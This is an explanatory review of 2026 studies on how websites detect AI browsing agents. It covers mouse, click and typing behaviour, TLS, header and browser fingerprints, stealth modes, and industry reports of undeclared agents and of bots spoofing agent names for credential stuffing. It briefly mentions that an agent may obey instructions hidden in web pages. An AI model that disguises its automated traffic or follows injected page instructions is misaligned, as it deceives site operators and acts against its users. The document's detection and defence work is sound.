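An agent that operates the clerk's own browser is hard to tell apart from her in a service's log. But a script in the pages of the company's expenses system can record how each visitor moves the mouse, clicks, scrolls and types, and a classifier can use that record to try to work out what produced the actions. Websites have long used such classifiers to keep bots out, and most label each visitor as either human or bot.

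In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how these classifiers handle AI agents. Four of the six researchers are at the Technical University of Munich. The other two work for Kontext, a Munich company that sells software for controlling what agents may do and so has a commercial interest in treating agents as a separate class.

### People, simulated bots and Claude

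The human sessions come from Capycap's *CaptchaSolve30k*, a public collection of 30,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHA puzzles. Players use the mouse to herd sheep into a pen, steer through narrow gaps or stack shapes. An average session lasts 8 to 15 seconds. The Munich group used more than 14,000 of these sessions.

The group generated 5,000 rows of bot data by drawing the value of each feature from a bell curve, rather than recording real bots on a website. About a third of the rows represent browsers that run without a window and produce no mouse or keyboard activity, another third represent simple scripts, and the rest represent bots that imitate people.

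The agent data comes from 1,025 real sessions in which Claude controlled the Chrome browser through the automation framework Playwright, working on ten tasks such as filling in a form, logging in and following links on Wikipedia.

The group reduced each session to 17 numerical features and seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the session contained any typing. These three turned out to be among the most useful:

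| Feature | Person | Simulated simple script | Simulated human-like bot | Claude through Playwright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-movement events per second | 15 | 2 | 8 | Few or none |
| Length of a click | 110 ms | 50 ms | 85 ms | Under 2 ms |
| Share of clicks that follow a sudden jump of the pointer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0 |

The values for people and bots are averages. The group used both the average click length and its variation. The classifier's input also indicated which values were missing, such as scrolling speed in a session with no scrolling.

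### Where two labels put the agents

The group trained four classifiers on 5,000 sessions from people and simulated bots, then ran them on the 1,025 agent sessions. Each classifier estimates the probability that a session came from a bot and labels the session "bot" if that probability is above 0.5.

| Classifier | Agents labelled human | Average probability of "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% | 0.63 |
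| Transformer, a neural network that weighs features against one another | 34.5% | 0.63 |
| Random forest, in which many decision trees vote | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors | 0% | 0.90 |

The neural network therefore classified about 400 agents as people. A classifier with only two labels must assign one of them even to an unfamiliar visitor, depending on which side of the boundary the visitor falls. The averages for the first three classifiers are close enough to 0.5 that a slightly different boundary could have changed the labels of many agents.

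Choudhary and colleagues argue that this result doesn't depend on how they simulated the bots, since the people and agents were real. But the classifiers learned the boundary from those simulated bots. For instance, the simple scripts usually made the pointer jump before a click, while the real Playwright sessions never did. On that feature, an agent is closer to a person than to either kind of bot in the table, which may partly explain why so many agents passed as people.

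XGBoost labelled every agent a bot. The researchers call this success coincidental because the model relied on missing scroll events and on clicks with no recorded movement before them, neither of which they consider specific to agents.

### Adding a third label

The group then trained classifiers to label sessions as human, bot or agent, using 1,025 sessions of each. It kept 15% of the sessions for testing, about 154 of each kind, and repeated the experiment with ten random selections for each of three types of classifier. The F1 score for agents was 1.000 in all 30 runs, so the classifiers found every agent in the test and never gave that label to a person or a simulated bot. Their few errors were in telling people and bots apart. The classifiers still detected the agents when the group altered the agents' pointer movements to look more human.

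The researchers take this to show that the problem with the earlier classifiers was having only two labels. But they had also changed the training data, since the three-label classifiers trained on about 700 agent sessions and the two-label ones on none. A fairer comparison would have included a two-label classifier trained on agent sessions labelled as bots. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that such a classifier would label agents as bots. XGBoost had already done so without training on any agent sessions.

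A third label is therefore not needed to stop agents passing as people, but it lets a site treat agents differently from other bots. For example, the expenses system could let the clerk's agent fill in a claim but prompt the clerk to submit it herself.

The perfect score also comes from 154 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to 2.4%. Choudhary and colleagues calculate a much smaller margin of error from 22,990 correct predictions, but these come from judging the same 2,299 sessions ten times. Those sessions include all 1,025 unaltered agent sessions, and each classifier had already trained on about 70% of them.

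### How few features were enough

Recording and processing 17 features takes effort for a website, so the group tested all 9,401 combinations of up to five features. Two features were enough to find every agent. With the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in click length, every session the classifier labelled as an agent was one; with the same rate and pointer jumps before clicks, 99.4% of the sessions labelled as agents were correct. Using five features raised the average F1 score across the three labels to 0.991, from 0.904 for the first pair and 0.926 for the second. Almost all of the improvement came from better separating people from simulated bots.

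A classifier using only the straightness of the pointer's path also found every agent, because it labelled every session an agent. Its precision was 0.33, since a third of the test sessions came from agents.

The classifier may need more than two features. According to the paper's description of its method, seven yes-or-no features, including one that records whether anyone typed, stayed in every combination. The puzzle players never typed, while an agent filling in a form does. But the paper also describes the failed one-feature classifier as trained on a single column, so it isn't clear which combinations included those seven features.

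### Signs of automation and signs of a model

The researchers had expected to recognise agents by a cycle of pausing, thinking and acting. They designed four features to capture it, including the variance of the gaps between actions and the delay before the first one. The classifier still caught every agent when they removed all four.

The classifiers instead relied on how Playwright controls a browser. When a person clicks a button with a mouse, the page receives a stream of small movements, then a press, and a release about a tenth of a second later. Playwright can send the press and release almost simultaneously, with no movement beforehand. The researchers conclude that their detector identifies "automation pipelines" rather than an agent's reasoning. This weakens their criticism of XGBoost, because the three-label classifiers also rely on what is missing from the record.

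The pauses may still exist even if the classifier doesn't use them, since it can already separate the sessions by mouse events. The security company Akamai reports gaps of two to three seconds between mouse activity in agent sessions and attributes them to the agent's "thinking", though a slow page could cause similar gaps.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that kept the automation software the same and changed only the model. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the same program, which turned each model's decisions into Playwright commands. They then used a classifier to identify the model from the timing and type of its actions. F1 scores ranged from 45% for the least recognisable model in its hardest test to 96% for the most recognisable, compared with about 7% for guessing. The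 most useful features were the variation in the gaps between actions, the average gap before a click and the delay before the first action.

A model therefore leaves signs of its own in a session, although the Munich classifiers worked without them. But the signs depend on the surrounding software. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on sessions from one control program and tested it on sessions from another, its performance fell almost to chance. Their study included no people or fixed scripts, so it doesn't show whether the same timings would separate an agent from either.

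### People and agents doing different things

The puzzle players had to keep the mouse moving, while Claude was often reading a page or filling in a form. A person reading a long article may leave the mouse still for a minute. The rate of mouse events, which appears in both of the successful pairs, therefore depends on the task as well as on who or what is doing it.

To check for this problem, the Munich group removed the features for typing, scrolling and the gaps between actions, and the F1 score for agents stayed at 1.000. Typing and scrolling therefore can't be the only explanation. But the nine remaining numerical features included the rate of mouse events and other measures of pointer movement, which also vary with the task.

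The recordings also differed. Capycap rescaled all positions to a 200 by 200 grid and recorded the pointer 240 times a second, while the agent recordings are events from ordinary web pages. A 100-unit jump crosses half of Capycap's grid, but a 100-pixel jump crosses only a small part of a normal screen. The Munich group also lists missing scroll-wheel data as a trace of Playwright, although the puzzle players didn't scroll either. The researchers coded the players' variation in scrolling as zero and the agents' as missing, so a classifier could have separated the two by that difference in coding.

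Other experiments make it less likely that these differences explain the whole result. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had people and seven agents book flights, shop and use a forum, and still found differences in how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

People on ordinary websites can resemble agents, though. The people Akamai's own model mislabelled as agents tended to be visitors who had opened a page, clicked one link and left. Suppose a supplier's portal receives 10,000 visits, 100 of them from agents, and 2% of the 9,900 human visits follow this pattern. If the classifier mislabels them all, it will count 198 human visits as agents, nearly twice the number of real agent visits.

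### Would a fixed script be called an agent?

The clerk's colleague could rewrite his nightly script to enter expenses through Playwright, following the same steps every time. If the script clicked the way Claude does, the page would record the same very short clicks with no movement before them. The three-label classifier would probably label the script an agent.

The study contains some direct evidence for this. In 524 of the sessions with altered movements, the program performed actions the researchers had computed in advance, so the model wasn't choosing anything while the browser ran. Those sessions fit the definition of scripted traffic, but the classifier labelled all 524 as agents and the researchers counted every label as correct.

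The simulated bots provide little basis for classifying a real Playwright script as a bot. On average, more than half of a simulated simple script's clicks followed a pointer jump, while none did in the real Playwright sessions. A Playwright script might therefore resemble the agent examples more closely than the bot examples, even though it uses no model.

The study included no recordings of ordinary Playwright scripts, so it can't show how often this mistake would happen or whether better training data would prevent it. The group could have written a fixed script for each of its ten tasks and added those sessions to the bot data. If the classifier had still separated agents from scripts, the four discarded timing features might have mattered, since a script does not wait for a model's output.

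Fayolle and colleagues included real scripts, treating Playwright, Selenium and Puppeteer as separate classes from agents. They told scripts and agents apart with few errors, but they used technical properties of the browser, including a flag that reveals automation, rather than behaviour. On a laptop, Canale and Soulis could tell an agent from a program that behaves the same way by checking which one contacts a model, but a website cannot observe that connection.

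Confusing AI agents with scripts hardly matters to a site that wants only human visitors, because it can refuse both. It does matter to a shop that welcomes customers' agents but not scripts that copy its prices. It also matters to a security team worried about instructions hidden in a page, because an agent may obey them, while a fixed script has no model to read them.

The label could also miss agents. Of the six browsing agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, OpenClaw, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse and Skyvern use Playwright, but Anthropic's Claude for Chrome works as a browser extension, and OpenAI doesn't document how ChatGPT Agent controls its browser. Choudhary and colleagues expect their result to apply to other tools that use the same control interface as Playwright, but they tested only one model with one set-up. Even with Claude, a page might record a different pattern of events if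 the model worked through the extension.

Extensions also let a person and an agent easily share a session. CHEQ, a bot-detection company, describes users who sign in, open a page and then hand the next task to an agent, with the same address and session throughout. If the clerk opens the expenses system and her agent fills in the form, neither "human" nor "agent" is correct for the whole visit. A classifier could label each part of the visit, but it would have less evidence for each decision. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify models from the start of a session, the average F1 score was 0.27 after ten events and 0.72 after 100.

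## Fingerprints of browsing agents as a website sees them

The classifiers in the previous section used only what visitors did on a page. A website also receives technical evidence about each visitor's connection and browser, most of it before the visitor clicks anything. In 2026 three research groups tested how well this evidence, alone or combined with behaviour, distinguishes browsing agents from people and from one another. Each group built its own websites, sent agents and people to them, trained classifiers on the records, and reported nearly perfect scores.

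### From network address to mouse movement

Suppose the accounts clerk's agent opens a supplier's portal. The portal's server first receives a network address and can look up whether it belongs to a home internet provider, an office or a data centre. A data centre address suggests software, but an agent running on the clerk's laptop has the same address as the clerk.

The browser and the server next agree on how to encrypt their connection, a step called the TLS handshake. The browser starts it with an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Different programs send different lists, and a tool named JA4 condenses each list into a short code. The code identifies networking software, so everyone with the same version of Chrome may share it. Fayolle and colleagues also recorded three codes from a single version of Chrome, because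 the message changes with the transport protocol and when the browser resumes an earlier connection.

Once the connection is encrypted, the browser sends HTTP headers with every request. These lines of text give the browser's name and version, the user's preferred languages and the reason for the request. An agent's headers can contradict each other, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, one header named a version of Chrome that runs without a window, while another usually named Microsoft's Edge.

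Code in the page can then read properties such as the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. The combination of these properties can be rare or even unique, although no single one identifies a visitor. The site collects data on behaviour last, because it has to wait for the visitor to type, scroll or move the mouse.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, set three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and summarising a forum discussion in a reply. Every visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, which kept stray crawlers out of the data. Seven agents completed 1,000 trials each. Five ran on the researchers' computers: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, the Claude for Chrome extension, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. The other two, ChatGPT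 Agent and Meta's Manus, ran in the cloud.

The human visitors were 56 undergraduates, who did each of three tasks three times. That makes 504 sessions, but the paper reports 546 and doesn't explain the other 42. It also reports that the most common browser fingerprint among the students covered 12.50% of their data, which is 63 sessions out of 504 but isn't a whole number out of 546. The discrepancy has little effect on the conclusions, since there were 56 different people either way.

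The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the rest, with these F1 scores:

| Evidence | Seven agents | Seven agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties (418 features) | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour (50 features) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The classifier almost certainly confused agents with one another rather than with people. Its score was 0.797 on the seven agents alone and rose to 0.822 when people were added as an eighth class. If it recognised every person and did exactly as well on the agents as before, the average over the eight classes would be (7 × 0.797 + 1) / 8, or 0.822. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical browser properties when they ran on the same Mac, and the classifier labelled all three as Atlas.

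The study's setup may have made it easier to recognise people perfectly from browser properties. The students used their own computers, while the local agents ran on three of the researchers' machines, which a classifier could have learned to recognise. The students also used a separate version of the site, which disabled scripts that collect identifying data to protect their privacy. Any resulting gaps in their records could also have helped the classifier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents may share browser fingerprints in practice.

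### How agents type, scroll and point

Behaviour depends less on the computer. These are the average typing times in the same experiment:

| Visitor | Gap between keys | Time a key stays down | How text enters a field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 ms | 97 ms | Keystrokes, often overlapping |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 53 ms | Keystrokes |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10 ms | Keystrokes |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11 ms | Keystrokes for the last 20 characters; everything before them at once |
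| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms | All at once, or by keystroke when the prompt asks for typing |
| ChatGPT Agent | None | 67 ms | Pasted with a keyboard shortcut |
| Atlas and Comet | None | None for Atlas; 3 ms for a shortcut that Comet uses on Windows | Pasted by the program |

The students' timings also varied more than any agent's. Speed alone is enough to detect most of the agents, but some also have distinctive habits. Skyvern repeatedly typed a phrase, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, perhaps because its model was testing different wordings. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. A site could detect this contradiction by comparing browser properties with behaviour, though neither fact would look odd by itself.

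Agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus mostly went straight to the part of the page they needed, which suggests they were working from the page's code. Others moved down in short bursts, as a program might if it had to take a new screenshot at each stop. The students generally scrolled further and for longer, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures, so long scrolls don't reliably indicate a person.

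Mouse movement differed most clearly between people and agents, as in the Munich experiment with Claude. All seven agents produced a single movement event at the button, then clicked immediately.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also put their site behind the free bot protection of Cloudflare, which serves more than a fifth of all websites. They turned on its controls against AI bots and had each agent do the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, while the classifier detected all seven.

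This is a warning to anyone relying on the free product, but the comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of these agents on the same site, while Cloudflare's product had not. Cloudflare's AI controls are also aimed mainly at crawlers and other bots that declare who they are. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself.

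Cloudflare blocked some requests connected with three other agents. For Claude and Comet, the blocked requests came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, while the browsers on the researchers' own machines continued the tasks. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products, which offer more controls.

### Agents on laptops and agents in the cloud

Fayolle and colleagues, at Inria, the University of Lille and other French institutions, studied how much a site can learn from a single request and the browser properties that accompany it, so they recorded no mouse movements or typing. Between January and May 2026 they ran one unprotected site and nine with defences such as CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free services. They visited the sites with three simple scrapers, three automation frameworks and six agents, and also browsed them by hand.

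Some agents passed every defence tested. Their fingerprints could still give them away, however, as the team found when it trained classifiers on the recorded visits. These scores are averages over ten random splits of the data and leave out the simple scrapers:

| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Network address and provider | 0.540 |
| JA4 code | 0.415 |
| Address and JA4 code | 0.791 |
| Browser properties and headers | 0.931 |
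| All of these | 0.993 |

The low scores for addresses and JA4 codes come mostly from local agents, which share most of their users' technical identity by default. On the researchers' laptops, Claude for Chrome and the personal agent OpenClaw used the same copy of Chrome as the people did, and had the same JA4 codes and network address.

Cloud agents were easier to identify. ChatGPT Agent always connected from the same provider's network and had a JA4 code that no other visitor shared, so the classifier recognised it from that code every time. Its browser always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Wang and colleagues recorded the same values in California, which suggests that the values come from OpenAI's servers rather than one laboratory's set-up. ChatGPT Agent also signs its requests, so a site that checks signatures hardly needs a fingerprint to identify it.

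Some agents that run in the cloud reach websites from home internet addresses. The cloud version of Browser Use came from 35 networks and Skyvern from 34, because both services route their traffic through home connections in the United States. Only 1% or 2% of their addresses appeared on lists of data-centre addresses, so a site that relied on such a list would have missed nearly all of them. Skyvern's browser did, however, report 32 processor cores, which is unusual for a home computer.

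### When disguise makes an agent easier to spot

Several agents offer a stealth mode meant to hide signs of automation, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often had the opposite effect. Crawl4AI, an open-source agent for collecting web content, replaced the browser version in its headers with an older one, but the browser still reported its true version to code in the page. It also gave another website as the page it had come from, although it had not followed a link from there. Either detail could look normal on its own, but the combinations were rare among real visitors.

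Browser Use's stealth mode failed in a simpler way. It connected from data centres, while the ordinary cloud version used home internet connections. A list of suspicious IP addresses included 98% of the stealth mode's addresses, compared with 2% of the ordinary version's. The two versions also had such similar browser properties that the classifier confused them.

The disguised agents failed some checks that their ordinary versions passed, though in a few tests the reverse happened. This finding applies to stealth modes that anyone can switch on, and we can infer little from it about an attacker who keeps every layer consistent. Kang and colleagues argue that such consistency would take a lot of effort, particularly in the TLS handshake, but they left the experiment for future work.

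### Full sessions and the first three requests

Kang and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, built MARK, a system that combines technical evidence with behaviour. They ran six agents 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They also recruited 30 people and ran 30 sessions with each of three traditional crawlers.

The test site had seven short pages, some with traps. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Another page showed a confirmation 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click, to show which visitors waited for it.

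The three studies' scores can now stand side by side, although they cover different tools and numbers of classes:

| Evidence (F1) | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Not tested alone | 0.540 | Not tested alone |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | Not tested | 0.852 |
| TLS | Not tested | 0.415 | 0.744 |
| HTTP headers | Not tested | Counted with browser properties | 0.790 |
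| Browser properties | 0.822 | 0.931 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | Not tested | 1.000 |
| Everything each team combined | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

MARK's perfect scores cover only the agents and the people. The paper also claims 100% accuracy for crawlers, but crawlers don't run the code that records behaviour, so the researchers left them out of the behaviour and combined tests. Crawlers scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on each of the other layers, which raises those layers' averages. Without them, the average F1 is about 0.64 for TLS and 0.70 for HTTP headers.

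The agents based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical technical fingerprints, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from TLS or headers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. Another possibility is that the team gave all three a similar browser to control. The agents' typing and mouse movements differed enough to separate them completely.

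MARK used full sessions in these tests. When the researchers gave it only the first three requests, its average F1 was just above 60%. That is far better than guessing among ten kinds of visitor, but a site that blocked visitors on this basis would make many mistakes. In some of its errors, MARK may only have mistaken one agent for another, which would not matter to a site that treats all agents alike.

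Early decisions are harder because the best evidence doesn't exist yet. Opening a single page can cause several requests, as the browser fetches images and scripts, so a visitor may reach the third request without having touched the mouse. Three requests also provide only two gaps to time. Timing gave an F1 of 0.852 over full sessions but stayed at around 30% throughout the first 30 requests. HTTP headers help soonest because each request carries a full set. An unusual priority number, one of the best clues to Browser Use, comes with the third request on a connection.

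Wang and colleagues studied the same problem by measuring how their classifier improved over time. With browser properties and behaviour together, it stopped improving after about a minute. With behaviour alone, it took about three minutes, and most of the agents had finished their tasks by then. Kang and colleagues suggest placing a harmless page in front of protected content so the site can gather evidence before it decides. This would give a supplier's portal more time, but every customer would have to go through the extra page.

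### What the near-perfect scores depend on

No study both included many people and compared their computers fairly with the agents'. MARK's 30 participants all used one laptop belonging to the researchers, so that the server wouldn't record their own network addresses. The high scores for recognising people by TLS (0.97) and headers (0.95) may therefore come from recognising that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to identify a machine, the TLS score for people fell to 0.84. Behaviour alone still separated every person from every agent.

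Fayolle and colleagues handled this problem better. They browsed by hand on the same two laptops that ran the local agents, so different hardware cannot explain how the classifier told people from those agents. But their human visitors were a handful of researchers using Chrome and Firefox on Linux, and a supplier's customers would have a much wider range of browsers, screens and settings.

The small number of people tested also limits what can be concluded from a perfect score. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 56 people, the true share of people it would misjudge could still be about 5%. With 30 people, it could be about 10%. The supplier's portal in the previous section had 9,900 human visits and 100 agent visits, so a 5% error rate would misclassify 495 human visits as agent visits. The actual rate may be far lower, but the experiments can't establish that.

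The tasks matter more than the headline scores suggest. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third:

| Task left out of training | F1 from behaviour | F1 from behaviour and browser properties |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Using behaviour alone, the classifier scored 0.999 on familiar tasks, but its score fell by between a fifth and more than a third on an unfamiliar one. It had partly learned the tasks, because an agent leaves different records when it fills in a long form than when it reads a forum. Adding browser properties recovered most of the loss, and the researchers take this as evidence that these properties add robustness. But the local agents ran on the same three computers for every task, so the classifier could use what it had learned about those machines on the unfamiliar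 task too. Browser properties might help much less when an agent runs on a computer the classifier hasn't seen.

MARK has a similar weakness, because its behaviour features include which pages a visitor opened. The Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern agents each skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs, while the researchers had asked people to complete all seven pages. That difference alone would separate people from four of the six agents, but would be useless on any other website. In each round of testing, the classifier also trained on 29 runs of an agent and was tested on the remaining one, which used the same prompt and pages.

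### An unseen agent or a new version

All three classifiers choose from a fixed list of visitors, so they label an agent that isn't on the list as a known visitor, possibly a person. Lugoloobi and colleagues, who identified models from agents' actions, found that Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest of their 14 models to recognise when the classifier was trained on it. When they left it out of the training data, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks.

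The task is easier for a site that only needs to separate people from software. None of the seven agents Wang and colleagues tested moved the pointer continuously, and a new agent might not either. Their data is public, so anyone could train a classifier on the students and six of the agents, then test whether it classifies the seventh as an agent or a person. None of the three papers reports such a test.

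Updates can also change how a known agent behaves. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Skyvern used keystrokes for the last 20 characters of any text, so it would have typed all of a short email address. When Kang and colleagues tested MARK, Skyvern entered an email address without any keystrokes. A different version or configuration could explain the difference, but a rule based on the first study would still fail in the second. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during their four months of work. Kang and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test MARK on later versions.

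People's browser fingerprints also change. Firefox 136 and Firefox 147 produced different JA4 codes because the newer version supports an extra feature. After a browser update, thousands of ordinary customers may have a code that wasn't in a classifier's training data, so a site would need fresh examples of people as well as agents.

The same agent can look different on another computer. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keystrokes and holds each key for one millisecond, but Wang and colleagues recorded gaps of 5 milliseconds and holds of 10. They attribute the difference to the browser, which queues events while it draws the page, then processes them in quick succession. A slower laptop could therefore change the timings that a classifier relies on.

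### An agent in the user's own browser

When an agent works through an extension in the clerk's own browser, almost all the technical evidence that reaches the supplier's portal describes the clerk. The portal receives her network address, JA4 code and screen size. It may also receive her cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. Fayolle and colleagues note that Claude for Chrome can inherit these.

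Browsers with a built-in agent cause the opposite problem, because a person using one can be mistaken for the agent. Comet had its own technical fingerprint in Wang and colleagues' tests, partly because of its fonts. But people can also use Comet by hand, and the fonts would presumably be the same, so the fingerprint identifies the browser but not whether the person or the agent is in control. None of the students had Comet's fingerprint, so the experiment couldn't reveal this mistake.

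Only behaviour is left in both cases, and people's ordinary habits can produce some of the same signs as an agent. The most important feature in Wang and colleagues' combined classifier was whether the visitor had pasted anything. A clerk working with her agent switched off might also paste an invoice number from a spreadsheet into a supplier's form. Her password manager might fill in fields without keystrokes, and she might hardly touch the mouse if she uses the Tab key to move through the form.

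## Agents that look like customers and attackers that claim to be agents

A single session may not contain enough evidence to tell the accounts clerk from her agent, but a large website can compare thousands of sessions. In autumn 2026, such a comparison revealed an agent whose visits to a telecom carrier's site had looked like those of ordinary customers. Around the same time, attackers on an online marketplace gave their software the name of a well-known agent.

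The security company Cequence (2026) reported both cases in November, in a study of agent governance that it wrote with input from the consultancy KPMG. Cequence sells bot protection and takes its figures from its own customers. It does not name the carrier or the marketplace in its announcement, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

### A fleet of browsers that updated in two days

The carrier's case began in September, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes a new stream of automated traffic that grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in as customers and passed multi-factor authentication, a second check such as a code sent to a phone. They read bills, checked whether old phones qualified for a trade-in and added new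 ones to shopping carts. In their requests, they identified themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

Then a new version of the browser came out, and the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. In the automated stream, the share using the new version rose from almost zero to around 98% in about 48 hours. Thousands of separate customers would be unlikely to update so close together, but a company that runs many copies of a browser in the cloud can replace them all at once.

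The carrier could not have identified the agent from any single session. Suppose it receives 100,000 sessions on the second day after the update, 1,000 of them from the agent, and 10% of customers have updated. The new version then appears in 980 agent sessions and 9,900 customer sessions, so a rule that flagged that version would be right in about 1 of every 11 alerts.

Suppose the security team has picked out 1,000 sessions that it suspects of having a common source. If they came from ordinary customers, about 100 would use the new browser version, with a standard deviation of about 10. Finding 980 rules out chance, and ordinary customers as a group don't update their browsers that quickly.

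The team has to form the group by a trait other than browser version, because a group chosen by version would show the jump wherever its traffic came from. Neither Cequence's announcement nor Help Net Security's article explains how Cequence first separated the stream from the customers' traffic. Shared network addresses might have been enough. In an interview with Help Net Security, Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI suggests looking for many sessions that behave alike or have the same goal. The jump also stops being useful as a clue once the customers have updated their browsers, and an operator could avoid it by updating its own gradually.

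A sudden update shows only that one operator controls the browsers. That operator could also be an employer that manages its staff's laptops centrally, or a criminal with a few hundred cloud browsers. The evidence for an agent is the launch the day before, the variety of tasks, and the second check at sign-in, which an attacker with only a stolen password would usually fail. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

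Cequence doesn't name the agent in its announcement either. Meta's Muse, a personal agent that shops, sends emails and fills in forms, would fit the dates, since it launched on 8 September, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Cequence had already reported in October finding Muse at more than half of the customers it studied (Lagonsin, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic*). In about two weeks after Muse arrived, its traffic rose almost sixfold at the median customer. Businesses that buy bot protection probably attract more bots than most, so the share of all websites that Muse visits could be much lower.

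### Declared, undeclared and disguised agents

Ahmed divides agents by how they present themselves to a site:

- A declared agent identifies itself, either in the User-Agent header, where a browser or other program gives its name, or with a signature.
- An undeclared agent does not identify itself but makes no effort to hide, so it leaves the usual traces of automation software.
- A disguised agent changes its identity or browser fingerprint to look like a regular visitor.

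He expects detectors that classify traffic as either "human" or "bot" to miss many undeclared agents and almost all disguised ones, but he gives no measurements. In the laboratory tests, stealth modes often made agents easier to recognise, which suggests that he is too pessimistic about disguise.

Whether an agent is undeclared or disguised depends on what its maker has changed, which a site may be unable to determine. An agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome sends Chrome's name by default. The carrier's visitor was undeclared if it did no more than that, but disguised if its maker had also removed the signs of automation. The header would have been the same in either case.

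Maynard, a senior director at Akamai, uses a broader term, "silent agent", for automation that works through an ordinary browser or customer session without a verifiable identity. He counts Muse as one, along with Instinct, a text-based assistant from a start-up.

One agent can also belong to two classes. According to Maynard, OpenAI's personal agent Dots signs its requests when it runs in the cloud but not when it works through the customer's own computer. OpenAI advises customers to try their own computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. The same agent may therefore return undeclared after a site blocks its declared version.

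### A false name on 414,210 visits

Ahmed's classes leave out software that declares itself to be something it isn't. In one week of October, the marketplace received 414,210 visits from software falsely claiming to be Google-Agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and failed, which Cequence took as a sign of credential stuffing, in which attackers try large numbers of stolen usernames and passwords. There were about three of these visits for every two genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

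A website can't tell from the User-Agent header whether the name a visitor gives is true. The visitor's own software writes the header, and anyone who can write a script can change it.

A visitor's network address is better evidence of its identity than the name it gives, because the visitor must use an address where it can receive the reply. Many AI companies publish the addresses their bots use, so a site can reject a request that carries a company's name but comes from a different address. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* applies this check to one day of its customers' traffic. About 6.3 million of the requests that failed were attempts to find private files, such as those that hold passwords. Roughly 1,600 addresses sent 94% of these requests, and most of those addresses used exactly 12 bot names in turn. No genuine bot belongs to several rival companies, so even without a list of official addresses,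 a site could have caught these impostors by comparing the names used by each address.

An address list doesn't help with an agent on a customer's laptop, though a cryptographic signature could identify one if its maker supplied it.

Attackers have more to gain from claiming to be an agent now that agents do more than read pages. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports the security company Radware's argument that sites used to assume good bots only read pages, so they could treat any bot that submitted a form as suspect. But an agent has to submit forms to book a hotel. If a site makes an exception for agents by name, anyone who uses that name gets the exception too.

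Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports Cequence's finding that, among established agents, the share of visits that involved signing in, booking, buying or managing an account rose from 1.4% in May 2026 to 13% in November. Most of that rise came from a 73% fall in visits where agents only read pages. Visits where they took action grew by 240%, which alone would have raised the share to only about 5%. Muse, however, took action on 51% of its visits in its first 30 days.

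Estimates of how often visitors use a false name vary widely. Cequence found that 63% of visits under the names of Perplexity's agents were probing for secrets. DataDome, another seller of bot protection, found earlier in 2026 that nearly 2.4% of requests using the name PerplexityBot were fraudulent, the highest rate for any bot in its count. The two companies counted different names over different periods, and each counted only its own customers' traffic, where one large campaign can change the result.

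The visitors' behaviour at the marketplace showed that they were attackers. One failed sign-in could come from a customer who has forgotten a password, but hundreds of thousands of visits consisting only of failed sign-ins could not. Cequence advises sites to treat this pattern as abuse, whatever the visitors claim to be.

A rule that looks for constant failure would miss the visits where a stolen password works, which are the ones that do the damage. If just one stolen password in 10,000 had worked, about 41 visits would have succeeded. An attacker who has signed in resembles the carrier's agent, since both use a real customer's password from an automated browser.

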